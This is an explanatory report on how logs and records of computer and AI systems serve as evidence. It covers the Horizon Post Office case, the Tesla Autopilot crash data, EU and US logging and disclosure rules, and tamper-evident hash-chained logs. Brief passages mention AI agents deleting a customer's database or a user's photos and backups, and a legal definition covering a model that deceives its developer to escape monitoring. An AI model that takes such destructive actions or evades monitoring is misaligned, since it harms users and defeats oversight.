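About 580 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office together in *Bates v Post Office*. The Post Office first denied that the Known Error Log existed. In October 2016 it accepted that the log existed but called it irrelevant, and in July 2017 it said the log was outside its control. The judge traced these changes of position in Fraser (2019), *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*. At a hearing in October 2017, the Post Office's barrister called the log "a complete red herring" and gave the example of an entry about a printer that works only if someone kicks it.

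The same barrister suggested letting the experts inspect the log anyway, which proved decisive. Both sides' experts found it highly relevant, and the Post Office's expert called it "a rich source of evidence". The log referred to PEAKs, which the sub-postmasters' expert had not known about. The Post Office then disclosed 218,000 of them, two weeks before the experts' reports were due. Others arrived later. In March 2019, during the trial, a Fujitsu employee identified a PEAK about one of the disputed bugs. The sub-postmasters received it two months later, one working day before their expert testified.

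Fraser found the Post Office's claim that it did not control the log "verging on entirely unarguable". In English civil cases, a party controls a document if it has a right to inspect or copy it. The Post Office's contract obliged Fujitsu to supply data for court cases, interpret it and provide witnesses. The Post Office had relied on what Fujitsu told it about the log. Fujitsu had also told it that old versions of the entries no longer existed, but about 5,000 were found after the trial.

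Fraser found 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, 22 of them with evidence of lasting effects. A 2010 note about one bug, then affecting about 40 branches, warned that it could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". Fujitsu could also insert, change or delete a branch's transactions without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and an inserted transaction looked like the sub-postmaster's own work. Fraser estimated that staff used this access about once a day over the system's lifetime. The exact frequency is unknown because Fujitsu kept no logs of the access before 2009, and from then until 2015 it recorded only when staff logged on and off.

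The two sides settled in December 2019, just before Fraser gave judgment. The Post Office paid £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal and funding costs.

### What the Court of Appeal held

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled on 42 convictions from 2003 to 2013. The appellants argued that they could not have had a fair trial and, more seriously, that prosecuting them at all was an affront to justice. The Post Office conceded the first point in 39 cases but the second in only four. According to the summary in *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the judges accepted both arguments in all 39 cases and quashed the convictions. The Post Office had treated a figure from Horizon, an unreliable system, as a real loss and had left defendants to prove otherwise. The other three appeals failed because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon's data.

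The judges were also troubled by how the Post Office had handled the risk of disclosure. In 2010 a senior manager had warned against commissioning an independent review of Horizon, partly because "any investigation would need to be disclosed in court". In 2013 Clarke heard that someone had ordered that the minutes of a call about Horizon's faults be destroyed. He warned that avoiding the duty to keep such records could amount to a conspiracy to pervert the course of justice.

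In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own.

### Whether the presumption will change

The legal presumption on computer evidence apparently still applies. The government asked for views on it between January and April 2025 and promised to publish a summary of the responses, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment on criminal evidence, backed by two peers who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). A minister, Lord Stockwood, has spoken of bringing the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

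The government's consultation proposed changing the rule only for evidence that software generates, including AI, and not for evidence that a device merely records. A model log would be hard to classify, because the model generates the reply while the system around it records the prompt and the time. The government also wanted to exclude breathalyser readouts from the change, which seems unwise given the programming fault in New Jersey's Alcotest breathalyser.

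The Ministry of Justice argued that a new rule would not stop a party from misleading a court, but could help defendants question computer evidence. Both points seem right. Reform should also replace the question of whether the computer was working with a better one. Nine experts told the government in 2020 that specialists would find this yes-or-no framing "wholly unreal", the Law Gazette reported. The question is especially unsuited to language models, because a model can run exactly as its developer intended and still produce a made-up fact.

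### The data from the Tesla crash

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. While he reached down for his phone, the car went past a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The couple had been standing outside the Tahoe, according to Local 10's *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case* (2025).

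Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla in federal court in Miami (*Benavides v. Tesla*). They needed the car's electronic record of the crash, but Tesla said it didn't have one. They recovered a chip from the car and enlisted a self-described hacker to decode it. He found the data, according to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*.

The hacker used it to make an annotated video of what he believed Autopilot had detected. The video showed Autopilot plotting a path straight through the parked vehicle, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*. McGee's inattention could explain why he didn't brake, but only the car's data could show what Autopilot had detected.

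The plaintiffs also showed that Tesla had had the evidence all along. Tesla replied that it had mistakenly believed the data wasn't there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), based on the trial transcripts, accuses the company of a deliberate cover-up. The verdict doesn't settle which account is right, because the jury could find Tesla partly responsible for the crash without finding that it hid data on purpose.

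On August 1, 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay more than $42 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages (Marquette Law School, 2025). Tesla argued that a pretrial agreement reduced the total from $243 million to $172 million, which the plaintiffs disputed (Lincoln Daily News, *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, 2025). At the end of August, Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the plaintiffs' lawyers had misled the jury by bringing up Elon Musk (Condon, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025).

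The judge evidently left the award in place, because the case had reached a federal appeals court by July 2026. According to the Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court that month to cancel the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that limit were based on Tesla's share of the compensation, the total would also be about $172 million. The appeals court does not seem to have ruled yet.

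Two vehicle-data specialists quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) focused on Tesla's weak driver monitoring and its failure to keep drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, rather than on the lost data. It would be a mistake to treat the $243 million as a penalty for that loss.

### Why the chip mattered

| | Horizon | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the record | Fujitsu, with a right of access for the Post Office | Tesla, but a chip in the car also held the data |
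| What the company said about it | It did not exist, then it was irrelevant, then it was outside the company's control | The company did not have it |
| How outsiders obtained it | Experts inspected the error log at Fujitsu during a lawsuit | The plaintiffs had the chip decoded |
| How long it took | About 18 years from the first complaints to the release of the error log, and 21 to the Court of Appeal's ruling | More than six years from the crash to the verdict |
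| What it cost | Prison or financial ruin for many sub-postmasters, and a £57.75 million settlement in the group case | An award of $243 million, under appeal |

The plaintiffs got the data from the chip, which also proved that Tesla's statement was wrong. They could examine the chip without first persuading a judge that Tesla might be mistaken. The sub-postmasters had nothing similar to examine, so they depended on a court and on Fujitsu's answers.

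Someone harmed by a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, is much closer to the sub-postmasters' position. If OpenAI tells a ChatGPT user that it has no reasoning trace for a conversation, the user has no device with data that could disprove the claim. A judge could order an inspection of OpenAI's servers but would probably want some evidence that the trace existed. A saved copy of the chat would show only the visible conversation.

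A company that uses an agent can protect itself by saving every prompt, reply and tool call on its own systems, ideally somewhere the agent can't reach. A log stored in PocketOS's Railway account could have disappeared along with its database. The company can also negotiate a clause like the one in the Fujitsu contract, giving it the provider's logs, help interpreting them and a witness if necessary. It should avoid a yearly limit on requests, since the Post Office used such a limit as a reason not to look at the logs.

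The Horizon case also suggests asking for more than the log of one incident. Fujitsu's list of known faults did more than any other record to change the outcome. An AI developer's nearest equivalents are its bug reports, incident reviews and failed tests. Customers will rarely have copies of these, and the car in the Tesla case could not have supplied them either.

A developer could deposit encrypted copies of its logs with an independent body that would open them only on a court's order. This would be expensive for billions of chats and would create another target for thieves, but it seems reasonable for agents that can move money or delete data. A cheaper option is to deposit a cryptographic commitment, a short code that would expose later changes to a log without revealing its contents.

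An outside copy protects against loss and denial, but it can't correct a record that was false from the start. If a sub-postmaster had saved every transaction, the ones Fujitsu inserted would still have appeared in the copy as the sub-postmaster's own.

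## Laws that require logging and let regulators demand the records

The sub-postmasters had no say in what Fujitsu recorded. A statute can require a company to log certain events before any dispute arises and to show the logs to a regulator. The EU's AI Act does this for some systems, but usually not for an ordinary chatbot. New US state laws require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but have little to do with logs.

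### What a high-risk system must record

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest rules on "high-risk" systems. Most qualify because of their intended purpose, such as sorting job applications or assessing creditworthiness. Others are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The "provider" develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the "deployer" is an organization that uses it.

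*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

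There is no such list for a hiring tool. A provider could argue that timestamps, scores and error codes are enough, although an investigator would also need the job application and the instructions the model received. The article also doesn't require logs to be protected against tampering. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) includes a check for tamper-evident logs among its instructions to assessors, but that check comes from an auditors' manual.

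Article 19, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 26, as quoted by Springlex, sets the same minimum for deployers. In the earlier example, an agent sends money to the wrong account on March 2. Under a 30-day rule the log is gone by April 1, but under Article 19 it would be kept until at least early September, so a letter on April 10 would arrive in time.

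Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. Suppose a bank builds a hiring tool on another company's model. The bank is the provider and must keep whatever logs its tool generates automatically, which may not include the full prompts and answers. The model's developer may hold the reasoning trace, but the six-month rule probably doesn't reach it because the developer isn't the provider of the hiring tool. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on this kind of system. Their paper, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, reports that a company building on someone else's model struggles to get the technical information it needs to show that it complies with the Act.

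The six-month minimum also does not apply where EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The minimum should be compatible with data protection law in most cases, because the GDPR's exception for records that EU law requires would cover these logs.

Article 18 requires providers to keep certain documents for ten years after the system reaches the market, including the technical documentation, records of the provider's quality controls and its formal declaration that the system complies. These documents describe how the system was designed to work, so they can't show what it did to a particular job applicant. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) points out that the two articles also don't require providers to keep the model available for testing. In a sample of 22 retired models from three companies, the median time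 from release to retirement was about 16 months.

### Which authorities can see the records

The main enforcers are national market surveillance authorities, the regulators that police products on sale. Under Article 21, they can demand a high-risk system's automatic logs if they give reasons. The European Commission's *Article 74* also gives them full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate.

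Source code is harder to get. An authority must show that it needs the code to assess whether the system complies, and that tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. Requiring tests and checks first makes sense for a language model, because little about its behaviour can be learned from its code, but it would have been a poor rule for the Alcotest, which had a memory fault that earlier testing had missed.

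Equality bodies and other agencies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain records. Since the 2026 amendments, they request them from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the company if necessary. A rejected applicant can complain to the authority and ask the deployer to explain the decision, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, but neither right gives the applicant the log.

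The provider must also report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to property. Article 73 requires it to investigate, and to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This limit on alterations is the Act's closest equivalent to a litigation hold, though it protects the system more clearly than the logs.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

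The logging and retention rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect a week earlier and postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from August 2, 2028 to those covered by product safety law.

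If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once the provider significantly changes its design. Further copies of the same type and model are also exempt. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes much could therefore operate for years without any duty to log. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, August 2, 2030. Few companies leave an AI product unchanged for long, so the exemption will probably cover fewer systems over time, but a claimant may first have to prove when a design changed.

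### Whether the Act covers a chatbot

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is not high-risk under the EU AI Act merely because its model is powerful, so Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 don't require OpenAI to log ordinary conversations or keep them for six months. Those articles apply if the provider markets the chatbot for a high-risk purpose. If another company turns the chatbot into a hiring tool, that company becomes the provider. The original developer must then give the new provider documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough to specify this.

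The 2026 amendments added a more useful power. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees AI, now alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. That covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with exceptions for areas such as policing, some financial services and critical infrastructure. Under the new Article 75a, the Office can:

- order a company to keep all data and documents it considers necessary for checking compliance;
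- demand access to the system and explanations of it;
- enter business premises in the EU, copy records and seal them;
- appoint outside experts and auditors.

The Office may use these powers on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. A company can decline a simple request for information, but any answer it gives must be correct. It has to answer if the Office issues a formal decision.

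Fines for non-compliance can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the fine could reach €600 million and the daily penalty about €2.7 million. Penalties of this size would give a developer a reason to keep its logs even if losing them would be cheaper than producing them in a private lawsuit.

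But the Office can use its retention power only to check compliance with the AI Act, which places few requirements on chatbots. The Act bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including their age, and using manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. From December 2, 2026, it also bans systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if that is the system's purpose or the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The Office could order OpenAI to keep teenagers' conversations if it suspected harmful manipulation, but it would have a weaker basis for ordering the company to keep logs of an agent that deleted a customer's database by mistake.

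The Office may use the evidence it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act, so Adam Raine's parents, for example, could not expect to receive it for a damages claim. But the Office must publish its decisions, with the main findings and any fine, which could at least help a claimant work out what to ask for.

### Powers over the model behind the chatbot

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, whether or not anyone uses their models in a high-risk system. They must prepare technical documentation. Those with the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, and document and report serious incidents. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years.

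Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can request this documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. It could presumably request test runs or a selection of user logs if they bear on one of the developer's duties. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a serious EU-wide risk. To do so, it can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. An evaluation shows how the model behaves in the Office's tests, which may differ from how it behaved for a particular user months earlier.

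The Commission has had the Article 91 power since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*. The 2026 amendments did not postpone these rules. But providers of models that reached the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply (European Commission, 2025). The 2027 deadline applies to GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, because it came out in 2024.

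National regulators can benefit from these powers indirectly. A regulator that can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to enforce access to that information. Under *Article 75*, the Office must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. This could help with the bank's hiring tool, if the model's developer still has the information. Companies that build products on a model can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to complain about matters such as missing documentation, but it doesn't entitle a company like Cursor to Anthropic's log of an incident.

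A voluntary code of practice goes further than the Act does on incidents. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise to keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years. The log will still be lost if the developer routinely deletes it before noticing the incident.

### A claim under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, disadvantages defendants who refuse to disclose evidence, though it does not require logging. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

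Suppose a woman in Lisbon subscribes to an AI agent that first went on sale in March 2027. She asks it to sort a folder of family photographs. It deletes the folder and the backup, and a recovery firm charges her €2,400 to restore some of the pictures. She can claim compensation because the directive covers the destruction of data that isn't used professionally.

Under Article 9, she must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her screenshots, the invoice and the empty folder should be enough, and she doesn't have to show why the agent failed. The judge can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", limited to what is necessary and proportionate. A request for one account's logs on one day, with the model version and any earlier reports of the same fault, should easily meet that limit. The judge can also protect trade secrets and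 require the developer to give her the logs in a form she can understand.

If the developer refuses to comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the agent was defective. She still has to prove her loss. She also has to prove that the defect caused it, unless the damage is typical of that kind of defect, in which case the court presumes causation too. Lost files are typical of an agent that deletes things it shouldn't. The developer can rebut both presumptions, for instance with a log showing that she approved the deletion, so it has a good reason to produce a log that helps its case.

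This is better for her than the American rule on lost electronic evidence, because she doesn't need to prove that the developer meant to deprive her of evidence. But the directive doesn't clearly cover a log that the developer erased under its 30-day policy before she complained. The developer could argue that it has not failed to disclose the log, because the log is no longer at its disposal. If courts accept this argument, a short retention period will be safer for a developer than a long one.

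The claimant would have other ways to prove a defect. The court must presume one if she shows an obvious malfunction during ordinary use. It can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. Breaking a mandatory safety rule creates a presumption too, and the directive's preamble extends this to products that lack legally required logging equipment. That could matter a great deal for high-risk systems once the AI Act's logging rules apply, but it wouldn't help with an ordinary agent that has no logging requirement.

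A claim about bad advice would be less certain to succeed than one about deleted photographs. The directive covers software but not information itself, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing a wrong health tip was not a defective product. A developer would probably compare its chatbot's answer to that tip. The user could reply that the chatbot's software produced the answer, whereas a newspaper only prints what someone wrote.

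Parties may also dispute whether a product came before or after the law's starting date. An app that went on sale in 2025 falls under the old law, but a substantially modified app can count as a new product. Replacing the model inside the app might be a substantial modification, which is another reason to ask for the model version.

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and some usually miss such deadlines. A private person generally can't enforce a directive against a company until their country has adopted it, so the teacher's lawyer would have to rely on the Portuguese statute and procedure. The directive also leaves any rules on obtaining evidence before a lawsuit to each country.

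### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system even before the injured person sued, if the company had already refused a request. Courts could also have ordered the company to preserve that evidence, and presumed a breach of duty if it disobeyed.

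The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal hurt businesses more than individuals, because businesses can't use the Product Liability Directive. The proposal's disclosure rule would not have covered most chatbots or coding agents, though, because it was limited to high-risk systems.

### California, New York and Illinois

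California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a very capable model trained with less computing power falls outside the law. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model.

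SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. This is the law's main record-keeping rule, and it preserves the full text of a safety framework or test summary. It doesn't require developers to keep user conversations, agent runs or the raw results behind the summary.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description, but doesn't have to include a log. The definition is strict, and includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring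 in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The PocketOS deletion would not qualify, because nobody was hurt. Adam Raine's death probably wouldn't either, since a chatbot that gives harmful replies isn't obviously out of its developer's control.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same revenue threshold but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their safety tests, detailed enough for someone else to repeat them, for as long as a model was in use plus five years. The final law follows California's more closely and appears to have dropped this requirement, which would have helped anyone trying to check a developer's test results.

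Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor is more likely than someone who receives incident reports to see the records behind a developer's claims. But a yearly audit will come too late for most logs that are deleted after 30 days, unless the developer agrees to save a sample throughout the year.

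### Investigative demands in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can demand records without first filing a lawsuit. It can issue a civil investigative demand requiring documents, written answers and testimony from a company it suspects of unfair or deceptive practices. The standard form also includes an instruction to suspend routine deletion of anything relevant. For an AI developer, that instruction could have much the same effect as the New York preservation order, without a judge's involvement at the start.

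If a company refuses an FTC demand for records, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce it. The court mainly checks that the investigation is within the agency's authority, that the demand is reasonably specific and that the records are relevant. The Supreme Court held in 1950 that an agency may investigate just to make sure nobody is breaking the law. A regulator can therefore investigate a pattern of behaviour that no individual user has noticed, much earlier than a private claimant could.

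The Washington Post reported in July 2023 that the FTC had sent OpenAI a demand covering, among other things, complaints about false statements ChatGPT had made about people. In September 2025 the agency used a different power to order special reports from seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, on how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. A special report can describe a company's practices in detail, but the company writes it, so the FTC would need a further demand to check it against the logs.

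State attorneys general have similar powers under state consumer protection laws. In August 2025, Texas sent investigative demands to Meta and Character.AI over chatbots that it said might be misleadingly presented as mental health tools. Attorneys general also enforce the frontier AI laws. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so California's attorney general could have reason to request the test logs behind a developer's public claims.

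Regulators generally keep the records they receive confidential during an investigation, and a private claimant can't get a copy just by asking. The claimant can request the same records from the developer in discovery. A regulator's demand may help the claimant indirectly, because records that a company saved for the FTC still exist when somebody sues later.

### Reports without logs

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to report incidents but don't expressly require them to keep the related logs. Similarly, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document serious incidents but lets them decide what the documentation contains. A developer could report an incident within 72 hours and let the log expire four weeks later without breaking the reporting rule.

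Deleting the logs after reporting a death to the state might break the duty to preserve evidence, because the company can hardly claim that it didn't expect a lawsuit. But California exempts these reports from its public records law, so the victim's family may not know that the report exists. The simplest fix would be to require developers to keep the related prompts, replies, reasoning traces and tool calls for a fixed period, perhaps five years, whenever they file an incident report. There are few incidents, so this would cost little and expose few users' data.

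The main duties are as follows:

| Law | Who must keep what | How long | Who may demand it | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk logs (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers and deployers: automatic logs under their control | At least six months | Market surveillance authorities or the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, high-risk documents (same dates) | Providers: technical and quality-control documents | Ten years | The same authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
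| AI Act, most chatbots run by the model's developer | Whatever data the AI Office orders the company to keep | Set by the order | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover, plus daily penalties |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers: technical documentation, but no general duty to keep user logs | Ten years for the copy held by a foreign developer's EU representative | European Commission, including the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
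| Product Liability Directive | No advance duty to keep logs | None | An injured person, through a court | Presumption that the product was defective |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers: unredacted versions of published documents, but not user logs | Five years | Attorney general, in an investigation or lawsuit | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers: a published safety framework, with no express duty to keep user logs | No fixed period for logs | State authorities | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
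| FTC investigative demand | The company that receives it: anything relevant to the investigation | Until the FTC no longer needs it | FTC, with a court's help if the company refuses | Contempt of court for defying an enforcement order, and possible prosecution for destroying records |

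## Whether a log is genuine and what it proves about a model

A developer that hands over a log may have altered it, lost part of it or recorded the wrong thing. US courts check only some of this before they let a jury see the log. Cryptography can expose later changes to a log. Even a genuine and complete log is much better evidence of what a model did than of why it did it, so an investigator may also need to run the model again.

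### How a US court admits a machine record

A party that offers a log at trial must authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Authentication and Identification* (2011), sets a low standard. The party needs only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the log is genuine. The judge decides whether a reasonable jury could accept the log, and the jury then decides whether to believe it.

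A party can meet this standard with testimony from an engineer who knows the logging system. Rule 901(b)(9) also lets the party describe a process or system and show that it produces an accurate result. The law professor Edward Imwinkelried, quoted in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, calls this provision "an odd fit" because the rule's other examples are ways to authenticate a single item. The difference between a genuine item and an accurate process matters for logs. Horizon's printouts did come from Horizon, but some of the figures on them were wrong.

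Since December 2017, parties have usually been able to authenticate electronic records with a signed certificate from a qualified person instead of a witness in court. Rule 902(13) of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers records that an electronic system generated, such as data from an app or the entry records of a security system. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, such as a phone or a hard drive. These examples come from Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence*. For the ChatGPT logs, an OpenAI engineer could certify how the system records chats, and a technician could certify that the copy on the lawyers' disk matches the original.

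*How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains that the certificate has the same form as the one companies already used for ordinary business records. The party must give written notice before trial and let its opponent inspect the record and the certificate. The "qualified person" can be an employee of the developer, so an opponent who doubts the log should use the notice period to ask how the system handles failed writes, deletions and edits.

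A certificate does not establish that a log's contents are accurate. Furman's (2026) *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* repeats an earlier official note that certifying computer output "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". But someone who suspects that a developer edited a log needs a specific sign of editing. The report cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which a federal appeals court approved a judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easily people can fake text messages, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in that case.

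The rule against hearsay, a separate obstacle, generally stops a witness from repeating what another person said outside court to prove that the statement was true. A user's prompts are a person's statements, but a claimant normally offers them to show what the model received, which the rule allows. A model isn't a person, so its replies generally fall outside the rule.

According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), no rule clearly prevents a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin considers this a gap. He would extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI and use its existing exceptions to decide which ones a jury may hear. The same gap would let Jer Crane repeat the agent's admission to a jury, which might take it for a reliable confession. Bellin's proposal would at least require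 a judge to consider that risk first.

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which Furman chairs, published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness and the output would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. For example, it would cover a facial recognition match if the only witness were someone who had simply operated the software. The party would have to show that the output was based on sufficient data and on reliable methods, properly applied.

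In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft from "machine-generated" evidence to AI and added that a party would ordinarily need an expert after all, but then decided not to send this version out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needs the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials have since been "inching toward mothballing" the project.

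The delay probably matters little for ordinary model logs. An entry showing that an agent sent a delete command records an event and contains no opinion, so Rule 707 would not apply to it. The rule could apply when a party uses AI to analyze logs, for instance to count the copied articles in 20 million chats. Whatever happens to the rule, the draft's official note is useful in such a case because it tells judges to consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

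The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c), on deepfakes, in reserve. A party who claimed that an item was an AI fabrication would first have to produce evidence of that. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than Rule 901(a) sets. The rule would not cover the simplest way to fake a chat, which is to edit the words in a web browser and take a screenshot, because that doesn't require AI. The obvious way to check a suspicious screenshot would be to compare it with the developer's log, provided that nobody had changed the log.

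### Building a log that exposes changes

A hash function turns any file into a short code of fixed length. The same file always gives the same code, and a file that differs by one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. A developer can use these codes to build a tamper-evident log:

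1. When the system writes an entry, it hashes the entry together with the previous entry's hash.
2. It stores the result beside the entry, so each hash depends on everything that came before.
3. Every hour, say, it combines the hashes of all the new entries into a single code, called a Merkle root.
4. It sends the root to an outsider, who records when it arrived.

Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, but a toy version shows the principle. Multiply the previous code by 7, add the new entry and keep the last three digits, starting from a code of 100. Suppose a customer tells an agent to pay account 214, the agent pays account 871, and the bank confirms a payment of $500. Somebody later changes the first entry so that the customer appears to have named account 871:

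| Entry | Original | Code | After the change | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account the customer named | 214 | 914 | 871 | 571 |
| Account the agent paid | 871 | 269 | 871 | 868 |
| Dollars the bank confirmed | 500 | 383 | 500 | 576 |

The change alters every later code, so an outsider who holds the last one, 383, can tell that the log has changed. The toy version is easy to cheat, because a forger who also changes $500 to $307 returns the last code to 383. Nobody knows how to find such a second change with SHA-256.

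The outsider's copy is essential because, without it, a developer that controls the whole log could alter an entry, recalculate every later hash and present a chain with no visible break.

Checking one entry in a chain is inconvenient because the checker has to recalculate every link from that entry to the end. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, remains. With four entries, A to D, the root combines one hash for A and B with another for C and D. To prove that C is in the log, the developer supplies C, the hash of D and the combined hash for A and B. The checker can calculate the root from these and compare it with the outsider's copy.

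Each level of the tree halves the number of codes, so the number of hashes in a proof grows very slowly:

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9

A proof for one entry therefore needs about 20 hashes in a log of a million entries, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, and about 36 hashes in a log of the more than 60 billion conversation records that OpenAI has described. The proof contains no text from other entries, so a user could check one conversation without seeing anyone else's. The developer should add random characters to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise someone who saw the hash of a very short message could guess the message, hash the guess and compare the two hashes.

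### What such a log costs

In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) built and timed a working signed log that records the decisions of a simple filter that checks requests to an AI system. On an Apple M4 Pro processor, creating and signing a record took about 0.14 milliseconds, and the system handled roughly 27,000 requests a second. Combining 100,000 records under one signed root took about a tenth of a second.

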